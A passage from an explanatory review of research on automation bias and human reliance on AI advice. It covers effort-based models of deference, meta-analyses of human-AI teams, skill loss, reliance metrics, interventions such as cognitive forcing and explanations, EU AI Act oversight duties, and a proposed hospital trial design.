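| Private life | Answers and advises | Facts quickly, personal advice slowly | The user | People feel surer of themselves | Strong for immediate answers, weak for later behaviour |

Having time to check did not reliably keep people from following wrong advice. Radiologists had the image in front of them and the farm analysts had the data, yet many followed the machine. The hotline screeners did better when scores were too low. They had heard the call, so they knew things the score left out, and this extra information seems to help more than extra time with the same evidence.

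The studies differ in method as well as setting, though. The screeners were doing their real jobs, while the largest effects come from experiments in which researchers controlled the advice and often set its error rate far above that of a useful system. Some of the differences between the rows may be due to whether the study took place in a workplace or a laboratory.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

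People may accept advice they could have checked because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for this from a framework that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. For each case, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out costs effort either way. A person who wants the best expected result accepts the advice when

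P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

The stakes are the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. Suppose the effort of doing the work is 1, the person would then be right 85% of the time, and the AI is right 76% of the time. With stakes of 10, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.85 − 1/10 = 0.75. The AI's accuracy is above that, so the person accepts its answer even though their own would be more accurate. Doing the work would gain only 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 on average, which is less than the effort of 1. With stakes of 100, the threshold rises to 0.84, and the person does the work.

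These are the stakes for the person deciding, who may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. Suppose a mistake does 10 units of harm to a clerk and 100 to an applicant, and accepting the AI's advice leaves the clerk 1 unit better off and the applicant 9 units worse off on average. The clerk who accepts has reasoned correctly, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not change the choice.

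Fear of blame, like the effort of checking, can lead people to accept advice from a machine that is less accurate than they are. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Suppose checking takes no effort and a right answer gains 5 points, while a wrong one loses 5 if the person followed the machine and 10 if they overruled it. Someone who is right 85% of the time should then accept any machine that is right at least 77.5% of the time.

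### Paying people to do their own work

Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would reduce reliance on an AI. They gave 180 people, recruited online, five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus for right answers they worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3p bonus on every image, while the other could earn a 6p bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

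| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

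Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. But people had already seen that answer, so they could press "solve", enter it again and collect the money. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have been honest agreement, but others were not, since participants wrote that they chose to solve images for the bonus even when they thought the AI was right.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one harmed it. They report both differences as highly significant, but the differences seem too small for that. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small could ordinarily easily be due to chance, and the reported test statistic of 5.04 would normally require about 6,000 people per group. The seven-point gain on images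 where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it could also be due to chance. The fall in acceptance is large enough that this objection doesn't apply to it.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers per person in the five minutes with the bonus and 16.3 without one. An employer with many cases waiting might reasonably prefer not to offer the bonus.

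### Where the effort model fits

The model fits cases in which people never checked. Each glance at the road took Uber's test operator a little effort and almost never revealed a problem. The farm analysts would have had to work through a second method to compare it with the agent's. In the film quiz, people asked for the AI's advice less often when right answers earned money, as the model predicts.

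The model does much worse at explaining people who had already done the work. Participants in the drone simulations had given their own answer before the robot gave its advice, so switching saved them no effort. Under the model, they should have switched only if the robot was more likely to be right, but the robot's advice was random. The model can still describe their behaviour if they believed the robot was better than they were, but then their mistake was that belief, and paying them to work harder would not have corrected it.

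The model also predicts that deference to a less accurate machine will almost disappear when a mistake could be fatal, yet airline pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine without using the other indicators. The model could explain this by the fact that nobody can die in a simulator. It could explain the Patriot case by the danger of waiting, since the crew had about a minute and thought a missile was coming. Both explanations are fair, but the model predicts very little if the stakes or the danger of waiting can be adjusted after the fact.

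The model also can't explain why people ignore good advice. In the model, effort only lowers the threshold for accepting advice, yet radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and physicians gained little from a chatbot that outscored them. If consulting the AI is what takes effort, the effect reverses, and the AI has to be better than the person by some margin before the person will use it. That might explain why a physician doesn't bother to type a case into a chatbot, but not why the radiologists underweighted predictions that were already on their screens.

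### Whether two heads are better than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They report each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

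The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
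| Results available for the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people performed better with AI than without it, but on average the person and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the agreement more convincing.

In the 2024 analysis, the result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team of researchers found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either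 alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule a machine. That is plausible, but their analysis can't establish it because it compares different experiments. The second comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher probably had some luck, and the combination has to beat that score. This can't explain a gap like the one for hotel reviews, but it may make the average look a little worse than it is.

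The type of task mattered too. When people chose between set options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). They may have done better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that difference (+0.19) could be due to chance. Most of the eight cases involve choosing.

The 2026 figures need more caution because AI agents did nearly all the work. The human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage, and the auditors were the researchers themselves. A second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong numbers when it checked 30 papers. But it may make the same mistakes as the first. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which suggests that small studies with unimpressive results may have gone unpublished.

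Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI would have done alone. The results also vary so much between experiments that neither average can be used to forecast the result in a particular hospital or court.

### Expertise, time pressure and explanations

Expertise can protect people from wrong advice, because experts are right more often and can check advice faster, but it does not always do so. It helped the radiologists who saw wrong ratings on mammograms, though not enough. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, also links misplaced trust especially to less experienced professionals who know little about AI. However, people with more experience of a task often have more experience of the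 machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged, and years with a reliable system may have made them complacent.

The pooled evidence is no clearer. In the 2024 pooled analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online job platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. That comparison is a crude measure of expertise, because the other participants included both students and surgeons.

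As expected, time pressure made the pathologists who estimated tumour cells rely on the machine slightly more. But Rosbach and colleagues note that one earlier study also found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while another found less. Both can happen, because a deadline makes it harder to work out an answer and also harder to read and weigh advice. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly a person can take in the advice, and a red box on a scan is much quicker to take in than three paragraphs from a chatbot.

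People can over-rely on a machine even when they aren't rushed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs using a simulated computer system. The system's wrong advice increased their errors even in the simple scenarios, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have shown it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that faulty decision support raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. In their review, Romeo and Conti stress how hard it is to verify the advice, which fits the effort model better than an explanation based on time pressure alone.

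The two pooled analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve accuracy, and that both very technical and very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and others, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, an explanation of why an automated aid might err made participants trust it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

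These results are compatible if explanations mainly make people accept more advice, good or bad, as may have happened with the medical students whose algorithm explained its diagnoses. The 2026 analysis compared people who had AI with people working alone, so accepting more advice from a good AI could by itself explain the result. However, the analysis tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so the result may also reflect some other feature of the experiments that used explanations.

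### What stays after the advice stops

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot ran experiments with 1,401 people for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They found that interacting with AI increased people's biases more than interacting with other people did. They attribute this to the tendency of AI systems to exaggerate biases and to the way people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

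Bias can grow when an AI exaggerates it and people then move towards the AI's answers, as an invented example shows. People looking at 100 ambiguous faces should call 50 of them sad, but they call 53 sad. An AI that learns from their answers doubles the bias and calls 56 sad. People then move halfway towards the AI and call 54.5 sad. If a new AI learns from those answers and doubles the bias again, it calls 59 sad and people reach 56.75. People's bias grows by half in each round. Their count would stay at 53 if the advice came from another person with the original bias, or if they ignored the AI.

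People can also keep repeating a machine's errors without any such loop, as they did in Vicente and Matute's tissue task. According to later work by Vicente and Matute, Kwong and colleagues explained the change they saw in clinicians by suggesting that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria and adopted them. Adopting a good AI's criteria would be a form of learning.

AI can also prevent learning, because people who hand over a task don't practise it. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers, who had to use a Python code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. The AI group averaged 50% in a quiz taken shortly afterwards without the assistant, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill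 developers would need to supervise an AI. The AI group finished the task about two minutes faster, but this difference could be due to chance.

How much the developers learned was related to how they used the assistant. Three groups of four, who had let it write or fix their code, scored between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Twelve others, who had asked it to explain concepts or the code it wrote, averaged about 69% and did as well as people who had no assistant. But the developers chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later.

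*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes tracking how well people perform without AI over time and treating any decline as a warning. The idea has been tested there only in a computer simulation. It would also miss some harm to beginners. Both groups of developers, for example, started with no knowledge of the library, so neither could decline. Beginners are still worse off if they improve more slowly than they would have without AI, and only a comparison group can reveal that.

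Few of these studies follow people for long. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026) summarises the experiments on flattering chat assistants as showing increased dependence, but participants' wish to ask the same assistant again does not show that they depend on it. The endoscopy studies lasted much longer, and their results conflict.

### Whether it is wrong to defer to a better machine

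If a machine is right more often than a person and the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong, following it every time gives the most right answers. On that view, much of what researchers call overreliance is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree, as they think deference can be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better at a task whose results people can't verify in a reasonable time.

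They address a narrower problem. They define weak automation bias as following a machine without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, and they regard this as negligence. In strong automation bias, people consider the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The effort model explains the weak form fairly well but hardly explains the strong form, because people have already looked at the evidence.

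A sceptic would say that the strong form is just sensible behaviour by people who doubt themselves. The pathologists who abandoned correct estimates may have been unsure of them. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure the person feels. They identify excessive trust partly by its outcomes, counting the 38 judgements that the AI wrongly overturned but not the 29 that it corrected. Their reply is weak because someone who follows the same sensible policy in all 67 cases can't be biased only in the 38 where the AI was wrong.

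Their example of a loan officer is better. The officer tentatively thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data included too few people with this kind of income, and defers anyway because the AI is usually right. Deferring is a mistake even for someone full of self-doubt, because the officer has a reason to distrust the AI in this case. The example is consistent with the claim that people should defer to a more accurate machine, but it shows that the relevant accuracy is the machine's accuracy on cases like the one at hand.

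Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player would very likely refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. So labeling advice as "AI" can make people more likely to follow it, even though nobody has shown that the label justifies this.

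Jovchevski and colleagues then argue that strong automation bias is wrong for two further reasons, the first being that it undermines autonomy. Suppose a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges and knows that the patient smoked heavily. The radiologist concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the AI called it benign. This action contradicts the radiologist's conclusion, so in a sense it isn't the radiologist's own. They concede that this argument fails for people who are merely unsure, since someone who trusts the AI more than their own impression acts consistently by following it. For these people, the argument depends on whether their trust falls as the machine's errors accumulate. It also depends on their workplace, because an organisation that demands a written justification for every disagreement may teach its staff to stop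 seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

The second reason is that the person has a duty to judge. Organisations keep a person involved in decisions about life, liberty or health so that someone answers for each decision with reasons about that case. Someone who says "The evidence pointed the other way, but the system is usually right" is giving a reason about the system rather than about the case. Jovchevski and colleagues even say that an error made through such deference is morally worse than the same error by a machine that people had openly allowed to decide.

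The duty that Jovchevski and colleagues describe allows a physician to follow the machine after critical reflection, and the machine's record is part of the evidence. The physician has to ask whether something about the patient makes that record a poor guide, and can follow the AI with a clear conscience if nothing does. A duty to reject the machine's advice would face the objection that patients want the right diagnosis. If physicians who always trusted themselves made 80 errors in 1,000 cases and the machine made 50, such a duty would harm 30 people for the sake of the physicians' integrity.

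Understood this way, the duty reduces accuracy only slightly and takes some time. It matters most where a prediction doesn't settle the decision, as with bail. But whether a patient has a clot in the lung is a question of fact, so a hospital could defensibly leave it to a machine that had proved more accurate than doctors.

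## How to test human decisions made with AI, and how to improve them

Before a hospital can safely leave a question of fact to a machine, it needs to know how often the machine is wrong, how often its doctors are wrong, and how often they are wrong together. Few trials measure this in real workplaces. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

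### Four experimental designs

Withholding advice at random shows whether the advice improves decisions on average. The machine still analyses every case, but people see its output in only some of them. Researchers keep the hidden output, as in the Dane County bail trial, so they can also compare people's decisions with the machine's recommendations. The design can't identify which individual decisions the advice made worse. An average effect of zero also doesn't show that the advice was bad, because people may have received good advice in a form they couldn't use.

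Researchers can learn how people respond to wrong AI advice by deliberately including some in a trial. A trial of a good system may show little about this because the system makes few errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and doctors working alone would have got three-quarters of those right, then it could mislead them in only 15 of 1,000 cases. If researchers make the advice wrong in 20% of cases, that number rises to about 150.

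The planted error rate is artificial, so researchers have to adjust the result to the real system's error rate. Suppose doctors abandon 40% of their right answers when planted advice contradicts them. If the real system contradicts a right answer in 15 of every 1,000 decisions, doctors would switch to a wrong answer in six of them. The true number could be higher, because people probably watch for errors less when they rarely see one.

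*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) used planted advice to test whether good advice makes people easier to mislead later. Managers worked through three business cases. One group got helpful advice in the first two cases and the other got none. In the third case, both groups got the same misleading advice to spend another $10 million launching a product that had already cost $90 million and was forecast to lose money. Like the earlier helpful advice, it had a "Bias risk" heading, but the text under it warned against stopping. In a debriefing afterward, all the managers learned that some of the advice had been deliberately wrong.

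The registry lists the trial as complete but gives no results. With 53 eligible managers in one group and 49 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a difference of about 28 percentage points in the share who ended up choosing the AI's option.

To measure an AI's influence on questions with no right answer, researchers can randomise which acceptable option it favours, as in the farm trial. A hospital could do this for an injury that its doctors are equally willing to treat with surgery or physiotherapy. If 70% of patients got surgery when the AI favoured surgery and 40% when it favoured physiotherapy, the AI's preference would have decided the treatment of about 30% of patients. The design can't show that any of those choices was a mistake. A third group, in which the AI argued equally for both options, would show whether balanced advice leaves doctors freer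 to decide.

To find out whether people lose skill after using an AI, researchers can test them without it before and after they use it, but they also need a similar group that works without AI over the same period. The Polish endoscopy study had no such group. Researchers should also repeat the unaided test a few weeks after removing the AI, to distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for the AI.

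### Why one session misleads

As people get used to an AI, they may rely on it more, start ignoring it, or get better at spotting its mistakes. All 274 trials gave at least some people advice more than once, but only 51 examined such changes.

In their July 2026 paper, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that advice can have at a given time. The invented figures below are for four similar groups of doctors in the twelfth month of a trial.

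| Doctors' experience of the AI | Right answers in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it all along | 84% |
| Had it until now, then lost it | 77% |

- The immediate effect compares doctors who have the AI for the first time with those who never had it: 88 − 80 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect compares doctors who have had it all along with those who have it for the first time: 84 − 88 = −4 points.
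- The global effect compares doctors who have had it all along with those who never had it: 84 − 80 = +4 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost it with those who never had it: 77 − 80 = −3 points.

A one-session trial would show a gain of about 8 points, twice the gain the hospital would have after a year. A short trial could also lead the hospital to reject a useful tool, if advice harms decisions at first but helps once doctors have learned to use it. Giving doctors realistic practice before they use the tool on patients would address this.

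If the benefit shrinks as doctors are exposed to more AI advice, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have started accepting all the advice or ignoring all of it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which. Planting errors in the advice would also help, since doctors who accept everything would follow the wrong advice more often than before, and doctors who ignore everything would follow it less often.

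Long trials can mislead too if they decide case by case whether to show the advice, as 52 of the 274 did. A doctor who sees advice in half of all cases develops a weaker habit than one who sees it every time. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with the AI more often the more they have seen of it. In a long trial, the error in the estimated effect approaches

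−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × h

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the AI's accuracy, and h is how much a fully formed habit raises the chance of agreeing with the AI. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial understates the effect of full use by 8 percentage points.

The growing automation bias in this model makes the doctors more accurate. The model assumes that they agree with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and the AI is right 90% of the time, so agreeing with it more often helps them. If automation bias mainly made doctors miss errors they used to catch, the trial would overstate the benefit instead.

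To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it on different dates, and some lose it on different dates. The design needs twice as many groups as periods, so a trial with five periods needs ten groups.

That is a lot of groups for most hospitals. In simulations of the automation-bias model, the double wedge needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the habit was strong (h = 0.2), and about 3,700 when it was weak (h = 0.05). For a small trial that needs only the global effect, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving each person the AI either always or never. The double wedge is most useful for measuring habituation and skill, which case-by-case randomisation can't measure without strong assumptions. The double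 wedge also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, which rules out chat assistants that adapt to their users.

### Measures of reliance and measures of influence

Even with a good design, researchers can get very different results from the same decisions, depending on how they define appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies into three views of it. Ten studies take the traditional view and check only whether the final answer follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Ten take the "appropriateness" view, also using the first answer and counting only cases where it differed from the advice. The other two take the "dominance" view and use every combination of first answer, advice and final answer to judge whether the machine's influence did good or harm.

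The table applies several measures to the invented person introduced at the start. This person made 100 yes-or-no decisions, switching to the AI's right answer in 12 of 15 cases and to its wrong answer in 6 of 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, traditional view | Wrong advice in the final answer, including the 5 cases where both were wrong from the start: 11 of 15 | 73% |
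| Overreliance, appropriateness view | Right first answers given up for wrong advice: 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Overreliance as a share of all decisions | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Automation bias as an odds ratio | (6/94) ÷ (4/96) | 1.5 |
| Self-anchoring bias as an odds ratio | (3/97) ÷ (12/88) | 0.2 |
| Influence index | Agreement with the AI after advice minus agreement before it, both adjusted for chance | 0.36 |

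The last three measures come from Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*. Self-anchoring bias is the tendency to keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. For both odds ratios, a value well above 1 indicates a bias. The influence index measures how far people move towards the AI, whether or not it is right. (The figure of 0.36 assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common.)

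Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In every study, clinicians answered, saw an AI's advice and answered again.

| | Endoscopy videos | Spine X-rays | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
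| Final answer agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changed their answer to the AI's | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The knee and spine studies had almost the same rate of agreement, but the AI changed many more answers in the spine study. The best argument for measuring influence is that measuring agreement alone would have missed this difference.

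Advice can change people's decisions without improving them. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists in the knee study too often overlooked correct advice, and suggest telling them more about the technology's potential. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If the radiologists and the AI erred independently, the AI would have been right in about half of their disagreements, so the radiologists lost little accuracy by keeping their own answers, unless they could tell when the AI was right.

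Another of their measures, the appropriate reliance level, has a more serious flaw. When the person and the AI are both right, the case adds to the score only if the person then becomes more confident. If the person in the invented example was already certain in the 70 cases where both were right, the score would be at most 21%, even though 86% of the final answers were right. So a low score may mean only that experts were already sure of their answers.

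The reported precision is also doubtful. For one group in the knee study, Campagner and colleagues give 68% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval that rounds to 68% at both ends. That figure is based on at most 720 decisions, which would normally give a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Many of the differences between types of user that they call significant may therefore be due to chance.

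No single score will settle these disputes, so researchers should publish how often each combination of first answer, advice and final answer occurred. Others can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people. One made them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

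Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect, but they don't give the size of the effect. They add that studies rarely check whether people engage with such methods as intended. Of their 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so some methods may look good because nobody counted how often people rejected correct advice.

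A remedy can halve overreliance and still make decisions worse. If the person in the invented example became half as likely to switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it, they would give up three right answers instead of six. But they would also accept six of the AI's corrections instead of 12, so their number of right answers would fall from 86 to 83.

Something like this may happen when experts answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. The knee radiologists also answered first and hardly changed their answers, but that study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may not have been the reason.

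Answering first also takes time, since people must read each case in full before the AI can help. It makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or lacks information that people have. It doesn't remove overreliance, which was common in the drone simulations even though participants answered first.

### Explanations, displayed confidence and dividing the work

An explanation helps most when checking it is easier than doing the task. A route drawn on a maze, for example, is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was to solve, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money a right answer earned.

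Many medical explanations, such as coloured maps that highlight areas of a scan, show what influenced the AI but not whether the AI interpreted it correctly. In the knee study, radiologists with low confidence changed their answers only for the better when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone. With coloured maps added, they made twice as many changes for the worse as for the better. There were few such changes, so this is a warning sign rather than a reliable estimate.

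Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest that explaining an AI's advice can have opposing effects on whether people follow it when it is wrong. They had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced its answer. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with giving up fewer right answers for wrong advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers.

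Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people accepted a correction from the AI. They randomised the explanations but not the attitudes, so other differences between people could account for part of the pattern. Still, a designer can't assume that an explanation that makes a system look more open will make people better at catching its mistakes.

Displaying the AI's confidence takes almost no extra time, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Raees and Papangelis list it as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw intermediate probabilities. The figure can mislead if the AI is right in only 70% of the cases where it displays 90% confidence. Even an accurate figure doesn't stop doctors from counting the same evidence twice.

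Dividing cases between people and AI means no one has to combine two judgements. The best evidence comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, where the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI can safely handle cases alone. If AI takes over the easy cases, doctors will see fewer normal scans and spend more of their day on difficult ones. That could tire them, so a trial of such a system should measure their performance over whole shifts.

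By comparison, single warnings and cash bonuses have had small or inconsistent effects on accuracy. If doctors can check a system's advice, a hospital should probably start with explanations that make checking easy, and use cognitive forcing only for the kinds of cases in which the AI has often misled people in tests.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and safety components of regulated products. Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which is called automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

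They believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although an overseer who rejects good advice can also do harm.

An amending law delayed the law's duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

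Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Suppose a provider explains automation bias clearly in its training course, and a hospital then gives each doctor one minute per scan. The provider has done what it can to raise awareness, but the hospital's schedule may be the main cause of the doctors' errors.

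Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is also weak protection by itself. In one of the tissue-classification experiments, most people knew this but still often followed the AI's wrong advice.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove automation bias in a particular decision, a court would need to know the right answer and what the person would have decided without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. A record of the person's first answer would help show what they would have decided alone, but most systems don't collect one. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

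### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies also let an agency defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and let the agency and the vendor blame that person if something goes wrong. The public gets a false sense of security, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was suitable in the first place.

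Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The child-protection hotline is a counterexample to the broadest version of Green's pessimistic claim about what people can do. Screeners there corrected many scores that were too low. But the county didn't know in advance that they would, and researchers found out only because a technical fault happened to create a test. The case therefore still supports Green's demand for evidence.

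Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that delay harms people. If a screening tool finds cancers that doctors miss, a year spent on justification and public review means some patients are diagnosed later. That is a good reason to make the required evidence proportionate to the possible harm and to let agencies collect it during a limited rollout, but it doesn't justify accepting a human signature instead of evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal would meet part of Green's objection if the standards required providers and deployers to measure how often overseers catch errors, rather than only to inform overseers about bias.

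### A test plan for one hospital tool

Suppose a group of hospitals with 240 radiologists is considering an AI that marks possible blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The hospitals could run a 12-month trial and randomly assign the radiologists to four groups of 60.

| Group | Months 1 to 11 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | No AI |
| B | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | AI |
| D | AI | No AI |

This is a reduced version of the double wedge with a single switching date. In month 12, comparing B with A gives the global effect, C with A the immediate effect, B with C the habituation effect, and D with A the skilling effect. Radiologists who work together may discuss the AI, which would make the groups more alike. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites where such influence is likely, but with only a dozen hospitals the results would be much less precise.

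The AI analyses every scan, including those read by radiologists who can't see its marks. If a radiologist's signed report disagrees with the AI, a specialist who doesn't know the radiologist's group reviews the scan immediately. The specialist also reviews a random 5% of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agree, because both can miss the same clot. The hospital treats patients according to the corrected report, so patients in every group benefit from the AI's findings, but the trial counts the original report.

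The trial plants errors only in tests, never in live work. Each radiologist reads 40 scans of past patients at the start of the trial, in month 6 and at the beginning of month 12. They use a separate copy of the software that can't write to any patient's record. The AI made real errors on ten of the 40 scans, missing clots on five and marking harmless features on the other five. The radiologists agree beforehand to take tests in which some advice is wrong, and they learn afterwards which advice it was.

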